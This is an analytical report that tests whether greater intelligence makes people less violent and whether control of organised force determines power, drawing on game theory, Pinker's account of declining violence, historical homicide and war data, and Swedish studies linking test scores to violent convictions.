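# Intelligence, Violence and the Control of Force

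## What intelligence, violence, dominance and coercive force mean

Political theorists, psychologists and economists have long asked how reasoning ability relates to violence, and how control of weapons relates to power. Two claims recur in these debates. The first, which this report calls the claim that reason pacifies, is that greater intelligence makes agents less violent and less inclined to dominate others. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for a version of this claim about whole societies. The second, which this report calls the claim that force comes first, is that control of the organised means of force determines who governs and who works for whom.

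The claim that clever people fight less is about what agents choose to do, while the claim that armies make governments is about what agents can make others do. People often confuse these claims, but neither implies the other. A village of clever, peaceful farmers may still hand over half its harvest to a dozen riders with rifles, or it may own every rifle in the valley and leave them all in a shed. If the villagers always hand over the harvest, nobody gets hurt, but the riders are as powerful as ever, so a count of injuries is a poor measure of power. A fall in violence, even one caused by better reasoning, would therefore not show that people had stopped living under threat. Likewise, proof that armies make governments would not settle whether clever people fight less.

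### Intelligence

Researchers have proposed many definitions of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what these definitions share and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition includes learning and understanding indirectly, since an agent without them would fail in most environments.

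The words "wide range" distinguish intelligence from knowledge. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that mastering one fixed and familiar setting is not enough, because the agent has to cope with possibilities it could not wholly anticipate. A stranger who works out a city's street plan in an afternoon is showing intelligence, even though a porter who has walked the city for thirty years knows it better. Schooling supplies knowledge and probably also trains some of what intelligence tests measure, so the two are hard to separate in data on real people. Money and soldiers also help an agent achieve goals, but they are best counted as part of its environment, because otherwise wealth alone would make a person more intelligent by definition.

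None of this says what the goals are. The definitions sampled in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) include the ability to solve hard problems and the achievement of complex goals in complex environments, and a poisoner could satisfy either. The omission is useful. If intelligence included concern for others by definition, the claim that reason pacifies would be true by definition, and no evidence could bear on it. (Whether a highly intelligent machine would come to want control over others is a separate dispute.)

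Self-control and moral concern are therefore different traits from intelligence, and experimenters treat them separately. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups of people who differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. They did the same for Conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes self-discipline, and for Agreeableness, which includes altruism. They could not have formed such groups if the traits always rose and fell together. Intelligence and self-control are harder to separate than this suggests, though. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people read out the letters on one side of a stream of paired symbols until a sign told them to switch sides. People with lower test scores ignored the sign more often, even when they could state the rule.

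### Violence and aggression

*Violence*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), requires an act to be intentional and forceful, and counts psychological injury and deprivation as harms. A narrower definition is better for testing the two claims: violence is the intentional use of physical force to harm, whether by persons, groups or states. This excludes insults and poverty but includes wars and executions, so a country with few murders is not necessarily peaceful. It also excludes threats that succeed without physical force, which is why the riders in the village could have no record of violence.

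Aggression is the wider term, and covers any behaviour meant to cause harm that the other person wants to avoid. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* divides it by motive. Reactive aggression is an angry response to provocation or frustration, such as a punch thrown after an insult. Instrumental aggression, which psychologists often call proactive, is planned harm done to gain something else, usually money or power. A debt collector who breaks someone's finger to force payment need not be angry. One act can mix the two motives, and *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute a strict division because one person may show both types.

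The division between impulsive and planned violence complicates the claim that reason pacifies. Foresight and self-control might well stop an impulsive punch, but a good ambush also requires them. *Honor in the Wild* reports the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's view that as our ancestors evolved more self-control, they became less prone to outbursts but better at planned attacks, including joint executions of bullies within their own group.

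Studies of children partly support Wrangham's view. *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children* compared children low in aggression with a reactively aggressive group and a mixed group, who showed both reactive and proactive aggression. Average IQ was almost the same in the low and reactive groups (99.2 and 99.6), but the low group averaged 11.2 on a planning test and the reactive group 9.6. Inhibition scores showed a similar gap. The mixed group planned slightly better than the low group, at 11.8, despite a slightly lower average IQ of 96. These results fit Wrangham's view, but *Caregivers' Grit Moderates the Relationship Between Children's Executive Function and Aggression* found nearly the reverse in 8- to 19-year-olds. Those who did better on a planning test showed less proactive aggression, and reactive aggression had no significant link with the score.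 The two studies used different tests and age groups. Planning ability makes an ambush possible, but it does not follow that good planners tend to ambush people.

### Dominance and prestige

Wanting to control other people is different from being able to. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* describes the wish, which psychologists call the power motive, as pleasure in influencing others and displeasure at outside influence. The ability depends much more on circumstances, such as whether a person has a senior job, money or a gun.

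Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, show why researchers need to separate power from dominance. They asked 179 employees about their position at work and measured dominance with a questionnaire about forceful, assertive behaviour. The 65 classed as power holders scored slightly higher on it (3.50 against 3.18 on a seven-point scale). Everyone then threw a virtual die five times. Participants believed that a total of 14 or more would get them into a better-paid study, but the researchers had fixed the total at 12. About 35% claimed to have reached at least 14. Power at work predicted lying, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for dominant personality. Part of the link may therefore exist because dominant people are more likely to gain power, rather than because power makes people lie.

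Dominance, in the sense of a social position rather than a personality trait, is rank or control that someone holds because others fear the consequences of resisting. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* takes its terms from the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who contrasted dominance with prestige, which is rank that people freely grant to someone with skill or knowledge, largely because they want to stay close to that person and learn. *Rebels with a cause?* adds that people tend to dislike dominant individuals and are reluctant to choose them as leaders, although this reluctance weakens during economic uncertainty or conflict between groups.

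Dominance and prestige are distinct enough to measure separately. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review, calls them largely independent and reports that researchers have distinguished them in North America and in small traditional communities elsewhere. In Kim and Guinote's first two samples, people's self-rated dominance and prestige correlated at only 0.22 and 0.16. A surgeon whom colleagues admire and a warlord whom neighbours fear both have high rank, so evidence that intelligent people rise to the top leaves open whether they did so through prestige or dominance.

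### Coercion, trade and persuasion

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make refusal worse for them. The threat worsens their outside option, which is what they get if they refuse an offer or leave a relationship.

Suppose a landlord needs a labourer for the harvest, and the labourer could walk to the next town and earn 10 coins a week. If the landlord offers 12, that is trade, because the labourer gains by accepting and can still earn 10 if he refuses. If the landlord instead convinces him that the work in town will dry up by autumn, and he stays for 9, that is persuasion (or fraud, if the landlord is lying). The labourer can still leave freely, and only his opinion of the alternative has changed. But if the landlord posts guards on the road with orders to beat anyone who leaves, the labourer may settle for 3, even though the job in town still exists. This is coercion,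 because the landlord gets his harvest by making the labourer's alternative worse. Economists have built a formal model of coerced labour on this idea. In family law, "coercive control" means a pattern of domestic abuse, which is a different subject.

Most modern philosophers start from Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out. In the landlord's case, the landlord wants the labourer to stay, so he threatens a beating that would make leaving worse than staying. The labourer believes him and stays, at least partly to avoid the beating. If the labourer leaves anyway, Nozick would say that the landlord only attempted coercion.

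The word "worse" needs a baseline, an account of how things would have gone without the proposal. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" leaves a customer who refuses exactly where she was, whereas a robber leaves a victim who refuses worse off. But Nozick also imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard treatment, asked whether refusal would leave people worse off than they ought to be, and whether they had any reasonable choice but to give in.

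Wertheimer's test makes coercion partly a moral judgment, which suits a court. To work out who works for whom, it is enough to ask what the labourer would do if the guards left. This works even if the guards have been there for fifty years and everyone is used to them. It leaves open whether the coercion is wrong, and it should, because police officers coerce people too.

Some writers use "coercion" far more broadly. John Stuart Mill thought that shutting people out of their livelihood could be as effective as imprisoning them, and some later philosophers have argued that an offer can be coercive if the person has no decent alternative. These are serious views about freedom, but they would make the claim that force comes first too easy to prove, because any economic advantage would then count as force. In the narrow sense, a landlord who pays 3 coins because there happens to be no other work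 is driving a hard bargain but not using coercion. Why there is no other work is a separate question, though armed men are sometimes the cause.

Coercive force is the organised means of carrying out threats, such as weapons, soldiers and police. Nozick says little about it in his analysis. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls that line of thinking the "pressure" approach, because it focuses on how threats press on a person's will. An older tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Thomas Aquinas, focused on the coercer and how some agents get their decisions carried out regardless of what others want. If the guards pick the labourer up and carry him back, Nozick's account does not cover it, since the man made no choice, but the older view counts it as a clear case of coercion. The older view also fits the claim that force comes first better, because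 it directs attention to who has guards.

The word "organised" matters as well. John Locke observed that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand is much worse off than a person exposed to that of a hundred thousand separate individuals, even though the number of people is the same.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the repeated game

Thomas Hobbes thought agreements needed such force behind them. In 1651 he wrote that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will perform afterwards, unless both are subject to some common power. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. Game theorists study a similar problem, the prisoner's dilemma, and have found a solution that doesn't need a ruler.

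The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbers whom the police hold in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The general version replaces silence with "cooperate" and confession with "defect". In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had people play this game in a laboratory for small sums of money. In one version the points were as follows, with the row player's score first.

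| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **You defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 50 points instead of 48. If the other player defects, defecting earns 25 instead of 12. So a player who cares only about points defects in both cases, and two such players get 25 each when they could have had 48 each by cooperating. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone.

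A repeated game is one that the same players play many times, so that today's conduct can bring reward or punishment later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another, and that both players follow a strategy known as "grim": cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who breaks the peace gains 2 points now (50 instead of 48) and loses 23 in every later round (25 instead of 48). The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). Keeping the peace is therefore at least as good when

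23 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 2, which simplifies to p ≥ 2/25, or 8%.

The threat is also credible. Once one player has switched to permanent defection, the other's best reply is to defect too, so the punisher loses nothing more by carrying out the punishment. The argument fails if the players know which round is last. Neither has future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. John Nash had seen much of this by the early 1950s. Commenting on an experiment in which two colleagues played the game a hundred times, he described the grim strategy and noted that it was an equilibrium when the game had no fixed end.

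Cooperation can be an equilibrium once the chance of another round reaches 8%, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium above that threshold. With these payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's student subjects cooperated in 35% of their choices when the chance of another round was one half, and in 76% when it was three quarters. Both chances are far above the threshold. But the first move is risky, since cooperating with a defector earns 12 instead of 25. At a one-half chance of another round, playing grim beats constant defection only for someone who thinks the other player is at least 38% likely to play grim too. At three quarters, 16% is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) reviewed many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and likewise found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium.

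The 8% calculation requires players to look ahead and to be able to retaliate against a defection. They don't have to like each other, so the repeated game is a natural place to test whether reason makes people more peaceful. If one player could disarm the other, who then had to keep cooperating whatever happened, the stronger player would get 50 in every round by defecting and 48 by keeping the peace. Foresight would give the stronger player no reason to stop defecting.

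## The argument that reason makes societies less violent

Steven Pinker makes the best-known case that reason reduces violence. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of violence, he argues that "a smarter world is a less violent world", other things being equal. He partly credits trade, the growing influence of women and the power of the state for the decline of violence, but suspects that reason is the most important psychological cause.

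Pinker starts from two trends: violence has fallen over the centuries, and people have become better at abstract reasoning. He describes two ways better reasoning could reduce violence. It exposes false beliefs that people use to justify killing, such as the belief that Jews poison wells. It can also change what people want, because someone who asks others not to hurt him will struggle to explain why he may hurt them. For Pinker, the second effect requires that reasoners care about their own well-being and belong to a community of reasoners who can affect one another's well-being and understand one another's reasoning.

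He also cites evidence that people who reason better commit fewer violent crimes on average and cooperate more in experimental games. But a difference between individuals doesn't necessarily explain a change in a whole society. For example, taller people earn more on average, but this doesn't show that Europe became rich because its people grew taller.

### Has violence fallen?

The evidence is best for homicide. Pinker, relying on the criminologist Manuel Eisner, reports that the European rate fell from about 40 killings per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) combined about 390 estimates from more than ninety publications and found that homicide rates fell by a factor of between 10 and 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth.

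The medieval figures are rough. In 1278 royal justices in London recorded 145 killings over about 25 years. If the city had 40,000 inhabitants, that is about 15 per 100,000 a year, but some historians think London had 80,000 people or more by 1300, which would halve the rate. Almost no English records from 1350 to 1559 are good enough to calculate a rate. Many medieval victims also died of wounds that a modern surgeon could treat, so attacks have probably fallen less than killings. The comparison still seems useful, although some historians think these problems invalidate it. An error of a factor of two or three would still leave a large decline, and the continuous records from Kent, which avoid the medieval gap, show a roughly tenfold fall between 1560 and 1985.

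War is much harder to judge, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Pinker's main evidence is what historians call the Long Peace, the period since 1945 in which great powers and rich countries have almost never fought one another. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argued that the calm could easily be luck. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, nearly all wars, that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. They also found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500.

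Cirillo and Taleb conceded in that paper that their data are not evidence for or against a lasting change in violence. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, their later summary for a Nobel symposium, went further and called the long-peace thesis statistically invalid. The concession is easier to defend, because failing to find a trend in data this noisy is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker had already answered an earlier draft of Taleb's criticism. He said that his book described the past and never promised that big wars were over. He also pointed to evidence that doesn't depend on counting rare wars. Rich countries had cut conscription and military spending as a share of income, and they no longer made plans to fight each other. This is a good reply in the case of France and Germany. His other point, that countries had almost stopped conquering territory,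 looks weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine.

Other statisticians have found signs of a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled battle deaths in 95 wars of all sizes between states from 1816 to 2007. They found that the pattern most likely changed around 1950, possibly for the better. Mathematicians at the University of York found two shifts towards peace, one at about the same date and another in the early 1990s. But the computer scientist Aaron Clauset explained in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the number and size of wars alone could prove a change. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, still described claims of a lasting decline as controversial.

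Recent years have not helped Pinker's case. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states, both the highest numbers since records began in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, though the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Conflict trends* gives more than 255,000 using the same programme's data. These totals tend to change. *UCDP* (2025) put deaths in 2024 at nearly 160,000, but a year later NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) gave 187,000.

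The 244,600 deaths come to 3 per 100,000 in a world of about 8.2 billion people. The Second World War killed roughly 73 million people over six years, or more than 500 per 100,000 a year in a world of 2.3 billion. (The wartime total includes many deaths from hunger and disease, which Uppsala leaves out, but that cannot account for most of the gap.) The world has more conflicts than at any time since 1946, but a person's chance of dying in one is still far below its level in the 1940s. Nobody knows whether the chance of another war on that scale has fallen. Pinker accepts that war could be less likely than before while the worst possible war is more destructive. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that Pinker's trends describe the average person, while technology keeps raising the damage that the most extreme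 person can do.

### The rise in test scores

In the early 1980s James Flynn, a philosopher in New Zealand, noticed that companies selling IQ tests had to keep resetting the scoring to hold the average at 100, because each generation got more questions right than the last. This rise, called the Flynn effect, was about three points a decade through the twentieth century. By today's scoring, an average person of 1910 would have an IQ of about 70.

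Pinker concedes that the gains are concentrated in abstract reasoning and are not in general intelligence, the common factor behind performance on all kinds of mental test, so he doesn't conclude that our great-grandparents were dim. In Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, Michael Shermer gives the example of a test question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. "Both are mammals" scores well, while "you use dogs to hunt rabbits" does not. Scores on vocabulary and arithmetic have barely changed. Shermer also retells Flynn's favourite illustration, which comes from the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with illiterate Russian peasants about a century ago. Luria asked them to imagine that bears from snowy places are always white, and then asked what colour the bears at the North Pole would be. They answered that they had only ever seen brown bears.

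Shermer thinks that people who group dogs and rabbits as mammals will more readily group strangers with themselves as humans. Pinker, who coined the phrase "moral Flynn effect" for this idea, said only that it was "not crazy". His own examples count against it. He quotes Theodore Roosevelt, who thought nine out of ten Native Americans were better dead, and the young Winston Churchill, who wrote that he hated Indians. Both men could easily have grouped dogs and rabbits as mammals. In *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, Randal Hendrickson similarly says that Pinker persuaded him that people in the past were nasty, but not that they were stupid.

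The concession also narrows what Pinker could prove. Even if a habit of abstract classification made people gentler, more intelligence of another kind might not.

The dates are a bigger problem.

| Period | Homicide in Europe | Scores on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1550–1900 | Fell steeply | No tests existed |
| 1900–1950 | Reached its lowest recorded level | Rose |
| 1950–1990 | Rose | Rose, with very large gains in abstract reasoning |
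| Since 1990 | Fell in most of Western Europe | Fell in some countries |

Most of the decline in homicide came before anyone had taken an IQ test. In Amsterdam, the rate fell from about 50 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth. The Flynn effect cannot simply be extended back over that period, because at three points a decade the average European of 1550 would have had an IQ of about minus 38 by today's scoring. Flynn and William Dickens suggested that the gains might have begun with the industrial revolution, but that was about two hundred years after homicide started to fall. Pinker could reply that printing and literacy improved people's reasoning long before psychologists measured it, which may well be true, but the IQ data would not be evidence for it.

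The trends after 1950 count against the argument. Flynn dated the great surge in abstract problem-solving to those years, and Eisner (2008), in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, studied a rise in interpersonal violence between 1960 and 1990. The number of young men and the supply of drugs also changed, among other things, so violence may have risen less than it would have without better reasoning. Still, if reasoning had a large and fairly quick effect, one would not expect violent crime to rise in the decades when reasoning improved most.

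The later reversal of the IQ gains provides another test of Pinker's view. In Norway, the scores of military conscripts rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then declined. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the decline also appeared between brothers, so the cause was probably schooling or something else in their environment, rather than a change in which families had more children. Norway's homicide rate roughly halved between about 1990 and the 2010s, as the lower-scoring men grew up. This hardly disproves Pinker's view, because scores fell by only a few points and people can inherit peaceful customs without being able to reason their way to them. It does suggest that small national changes in test scores have little effect on violence. The decline also shows that the gains can reverse, which weakens the case for expecting reason to make societies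 steadily more peaceful.

### From false beliefs to the expanding circle

Pinker's claim that reason reduces violence by correcting false beliefs is plausible, but only for violence that rests on a mistake. Witch burning depended on a belief in witches, and Europeans stopped it as educated people stopped believing. A king who invades his neighbour for a silver mine may be right about the silver, so correcting false beliefs would not stop him. Intelligent people also don't automatically discard false beliefs. Around 1900 many professors taught that humanity was divided into higher and lower races, and they gave the idea a scientific respectability that uneducated bigots could not have given it.

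Pinker's more ambitious claim is that reasoning leads people to care about others. He draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which begins with the fact that humans, like other social animals, help their relatives and those who return favours. Once people can talk, however, they have to defend their conduct to the rest of the group, and "it's good for me" doesn't persuade anyone else. A speaker who wants agreement must offer reasons that others could accept too, which means treating his own interests as no more important than theirs. The same reasoning applies if somebody asks why the group's interests should count for more than those of outsiders. The circle of moral concern can therefore grow from the family to the tribe, the nation and all of humanity, and Singer would include animals. He compared reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further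 than they meant to go.

In Pinker's version of the argument, if I tell you that it is bad for you to hurt me, I must also accept that it is bad for me to hurt you, because the difference between "me" and "you" has no logical significance.

The philosopher Gary Gutting objected that logic requires consistency, not equality. Suppose an officer believes that officers may strike privates and that privates may not strike back. He is consistent as long as he agrees that, if he were a private, officers would be allowed to strike him. Consistency rules out special treatment for one named person but not for a rank, a nation or a creed. To reach Singer's conclusion, people also have to think that rank and nationality don't matter morally, and argument alone may not convince them of that. Hendrickson adds that hardly anyone believes they owe a stranger as much as a close friend, however good the argument.

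A simpler way to avoid the escalator of reason is to make no moral argument at all. A robber who says "give me your wallet or I'll shoot" makes no claim about what is good or bad for people in general. He doesn't need his victim to agree with him, so he doesn't need a principle the victim could accept. Singer's and Pinker's arguments apply only to people who have to persuade one another.

### Did the state do it?

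States gave people another reason to stop killing each other. In the 1930s the German sociologist Norbert Elias proposed that Europeans had learned self-control as kings took the right to use force away from feuding lords and as people came to depend on one another economically. Someone who lives under a strong court and needs his neighbours' business has good reason to hold his temper. Eisner notes that historians of crime found their data fitted Elias's theory surprisingly well. Pinker accepts much of the theory and lists "Leviathan", his term for the state's power to deter and punish violence, among the main forces behind the decline.

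The timing favors the state as the explanation, since European monarchies grew stronger in the same centuries that homicide fell. Eisner also found that killings by the elite fell more than killings by everyone else. This fits Elias's account, because it was nobles who had kept private armies and habitually fought duels. But it also fits Pinker's, since nobles were among the first to get an education, so the finding doesn't settle which explanation is right.

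Force and reason probably worked together. The threat of hanging deters only people who stop to think about it, so the same threat would deter more people if they had more foresight. Elias expected restraint to come partly through foresight. If so, reasoning reduces violence by making people more likely to heed threats, and the long fall in homicide is evidence for the importance of armed force at least as much as for that of reason.

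Courts and constables can explain why neighbours stopped knifing one another in quarrels like one over a game of chess in thirteenth-century London, but not why governments stopped torturing suspects and burning heretics. Those practices frightened subjects and did the ruler no harm. Pinker's argument is strongest here. Writers such as Voltaire and Cesare Beccaria argued against judicial cruelty in books that people read across Europe, and within a few generations many governments gave it up. Yet strong states have also been the worst killers. Cirillo and Taleb's list of conflicts includes the victims of Stalin's and Mao's governments, both of which had firm control over ordinary crime.

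### Victims who cannot hit back

Pinker's first condition, that reasoners care about their own well-being, holds for nearly everyone. The second can fail more easily, because it requires that other people can both affect the reasoner's well-being and follow his reasoning. If they can't hurt him or withhold anything he wants, self-interest gives him no reason to listen to them.

Pinker argues that intelligent players in a prisoner's dilemma will see the benefits of cooperating and realise that the other player sees them too, according to *Blogging Better Angels*, Big Think's summary of his book. But here too, as in the repeated game, foresight restrains a player only while the other can retaliate.

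Once Europeans had colonies, they often met people who could not retaliate. In 1898 a British-led army at Omdurman, in Sudan, used machine guns and artillery to kill more than 10,000 men, and lost about 50 of its own. England at the time was one of the safest countries in history, with roughly one homicide per 100,000 people a year. Reasoning, courts and trade had all helped reduce violence at home, but none of them protected the Sudanese. Hendrickson complains, fairly, that Pinker hardly mentions colonialism in his account of how Europeans became civilised.

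Uppsala University counted about 76,500 people killed in 2025 in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians. Many of them died in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, where a paramilitary force massacred inhabitants after it had won the battle and they could no longer resist.

Yet people do sometimes restrain themselves when they have nothing to fear. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions against it. Enslaved people in Haiti had just won their freedom by revolt, but a shopkeeper in Manchester was in no danger from such revolts. Laws against cruelty to animals are an even clearer case, since animals can neither argue nor organise. These reforms support Singer's view that concern can spread to those outside the group, but they do not support an argument from self-interest. The petitioners needed sympathy or a moral principle, and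 an agent can be highly intelligent without either. Such concern also tends to stop where it would require a large sacrifice. Many countries forbid beating a dog, but people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

### Educated perpetrators

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met at a villa beside the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the deportation and murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. After the war, an American army psychologist, Gustave Gilbert, gave IQ tests to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. They averaged 128, a score that only about 3% of people exceed. Hermann Göring, head of the air force, scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published a crude antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

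These men show that even great intelligence or education may not stop a person from committing atrocities, and that intelligence can make an atrocity larger. Murdering millions of people across a continent took railway timetables, legal definitions and cooperation between ministries, which a drunken mob could not have organized. The leaders also acted deliberately. In a speech to SS officers at Posen in 1943, Heinrich Himmler used argument to help them overcome the pity they might naturally feel for their victims.

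But the scores are not evidence that intelligence makes people cruel. Intelligent people tend to run ministries under any kind of government, and Gilbert had no comparison group, such as British ministers or Germans who had refused to serve the regime. The highest scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht at 143, was one of three defendants whom the court acquitted. Pinker claims only that better reasoning reduces violence on average, other things being equal. The scores of 21 men whom prosecutors picked for their part in a criminal government can't show whether he is right.

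Pinker could add that Nazi Germany failed his second condition. The regime had jailed or exiled its critics, and it had driven Jews out of the universities, the courts and the newspapers before it began to kill them. This is a fair defence, but if reason restrains people only towards those who can answer back, somebody first has to protect their ability to do so. In Germany the government had used its police to take that ability away, so the Jews of Berlin, who could reason as well as the fifteen men at the villa, had no means of making them listen.

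## What studies of people find about intelligence, violent crime and cooperation

The Nuremberg defendants were too few and too unusual to show whether intelligent people are less violent on average. Sweden's records are much better evidence. For decades the country gave nearly every young man an intelligence test when he reported for military service, and its crime register covers every conviction since 1973.

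### Test scores and violent convictions

In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked army intelligence test results to criminal records for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The men took the test at about 18, and the army scored it on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers looked for convictions up to 2009 for violent crimes, which ranged from threats and assault to robbery, arson and homicide, but left out sexual offences.

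Their most detailed analysis covers pairs of full brothers. Of these men, 6.6% had at least one violent conviction. The convicted men averaged 3.9 on the test, and the others averaged 5.2. The conviction rate kept falling as scores rose, across the whole scale, so the pattern does not come only from a small group with very low scores.

The researchers used a probit model, which treats a man's chance of a conviction as the area in the lower tail of a bell curve. For the overall conviction rate of 6.6%, the tail begins 1.51 standard deviations below the middle of the curve. The model's coefficient was −0.19, so each extra test point moves the start of the tail 0.19 standard deviations further below the middle. For a man who scores two points above average, the tail begins at 1.51 + 0.38 = 1.89, so his chance is about 3%. For a man two points below average, it begins at 1.13, and his chance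 is about 13%. These figures are approximate because they assume that a man with an average score has exactly the overall rate.

A fourfold difference is large. Still, about 87% of men with the lower score had no violent conviction either.

### Comparing brothers

A violent or chaotic home could lower a boy's test score and also make him more likely to hit people. Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for family income, the size of the town and whether the boy lived with a single mother. The coefficient barely changed, from −0.19 to −0.18. But a census doesn't record whether parents beat their children or read to them, so this adjustment could have missed most of the home's influence.

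Brothers who grow up together share much of their home life, so the researchers compared one pair of full brothers from each of 119,195 families. The brother with the higher score was less likely to have a conviction, but the coefficient fell to −0.10. It was −0.13 between half-brothers who grew up together and −0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart. The association was weaker when brothers had shared more of their upbringing, which suggests that something in the family had affected both scores and violence.

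With a coefficient of −0.10, the same calculation gives a chance of about 4.4% for a man two points above average and about 9.6%, roughly twice as high, for a man two points below.

Part of the fall from −0.19 to −0.10 comes from imperfect tests. Suppose a tenth of the variation in scores is luck, such as a bad night's sleep before the test. Brothers tend to have similar scores (the correlation was 0.49), so comparing them removes about half of the variation. But it removes none of the luck, because one brother's bad night is unrelated to the other's. Luck then makes up about a fifth of the remaining variation, and a noisier measure produces a weaker association. In this example, the coefficient would fall to −0.17 even if upbringing had no influence. If a fifth of the original variation were luck, the coefficient would fall to −0.14.

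Frisell and colleagues think the test's true accuracy lies in that range. The coefficient they found was even lower, so family background must explain part of the association. After allowing for luck in this way, about 60 to 70% of the association remains.

The association that remains when brothers are compared may not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half of their genes, so one could inherit both higher intelligence and a calmer temperament. Frisell and colleagues mention impulsiveness as a possible explanation that comparing brothers would not rule out.

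The conscription data include few people with an intellectual disability, because the army usually excused them, so studying them separately is a useful check. *Association of intellectual disability with violent and sexual crime and victimization* (Latvala, Tideman and colleagues, 2023) followed 1.23 million people born in Sweden between 1980 and 1991. By the age of 34, about 9% of men with a mild intellectual disability alone had a violent conviction, compared with 30% of those who also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition that often involves acting on impulse. Among men with an intellectual disability, only those who also had ADHD had a higher risk of a violent conviction than men without an intellectual disability, ADHD or autism.

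The results suggest that poor impulse control matters more than poor reasoning in men's non-sexual violence, because men with an intellectual disability but no ADHD did not have a high rate of it. Some of these men probably lived under close supervision, however, which would have given them fewer chances to get into fights. The pattern was also different for sexual offences and for women, whose risk was higher even without ADHD.

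### What convictions miss

A conviction requires somebody to report the crime, the police to find the offender and a court to find him guilty. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and may do worse under questioning, which would exaggerate the link between low scores and violence. Latvala and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with police suspicions instead of convictions, so the courts were probably not the main source of bias. But records of police suspicions also leave out offenders the police never noticed.

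Differences in detection are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.4% and 9.6%. The police and courts would have to catch lower-scoring offenders more than twice as often as higher-scoring ones. That seems too large a difference for fights in front of witnesses, though perhaps not for carefully worded threats.

The omission of official violence is more serious. A minister who signs a deportation order, or a general who orders the shelling of a town, is rarely convicted of assault. The officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews did not need to attack anyone themselves. Most people killed by organised violence in 2025 died because of decisions by governments and commanders who will probably never appear in a register like Sweden's. These decision-makers have usually passed exams and won promotions, so they are unlikely to be less intelligent than average.

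The Swedish data therefore concern violence that the state forbids and usually punishes. A man who can think ahead has a good reason to avoid such violence, even if he does not care about the victim. Foresight would not restrain a man whose superiors will reward him for violence.

### Do more years at school reduce violence?

Ideally, researchers would raise some people's reasoning ability without changing anything else about them. School reforms are the nearest large-scale equivalent. Between 1949 and 1962, Sweden raised compulsory schooling from seven or eight years to nine and stopped separating stronger and weaker pupils at an early age. It introduced the reform one municipality at a time, so children of the same age had to stay at school longer in some places than in others.

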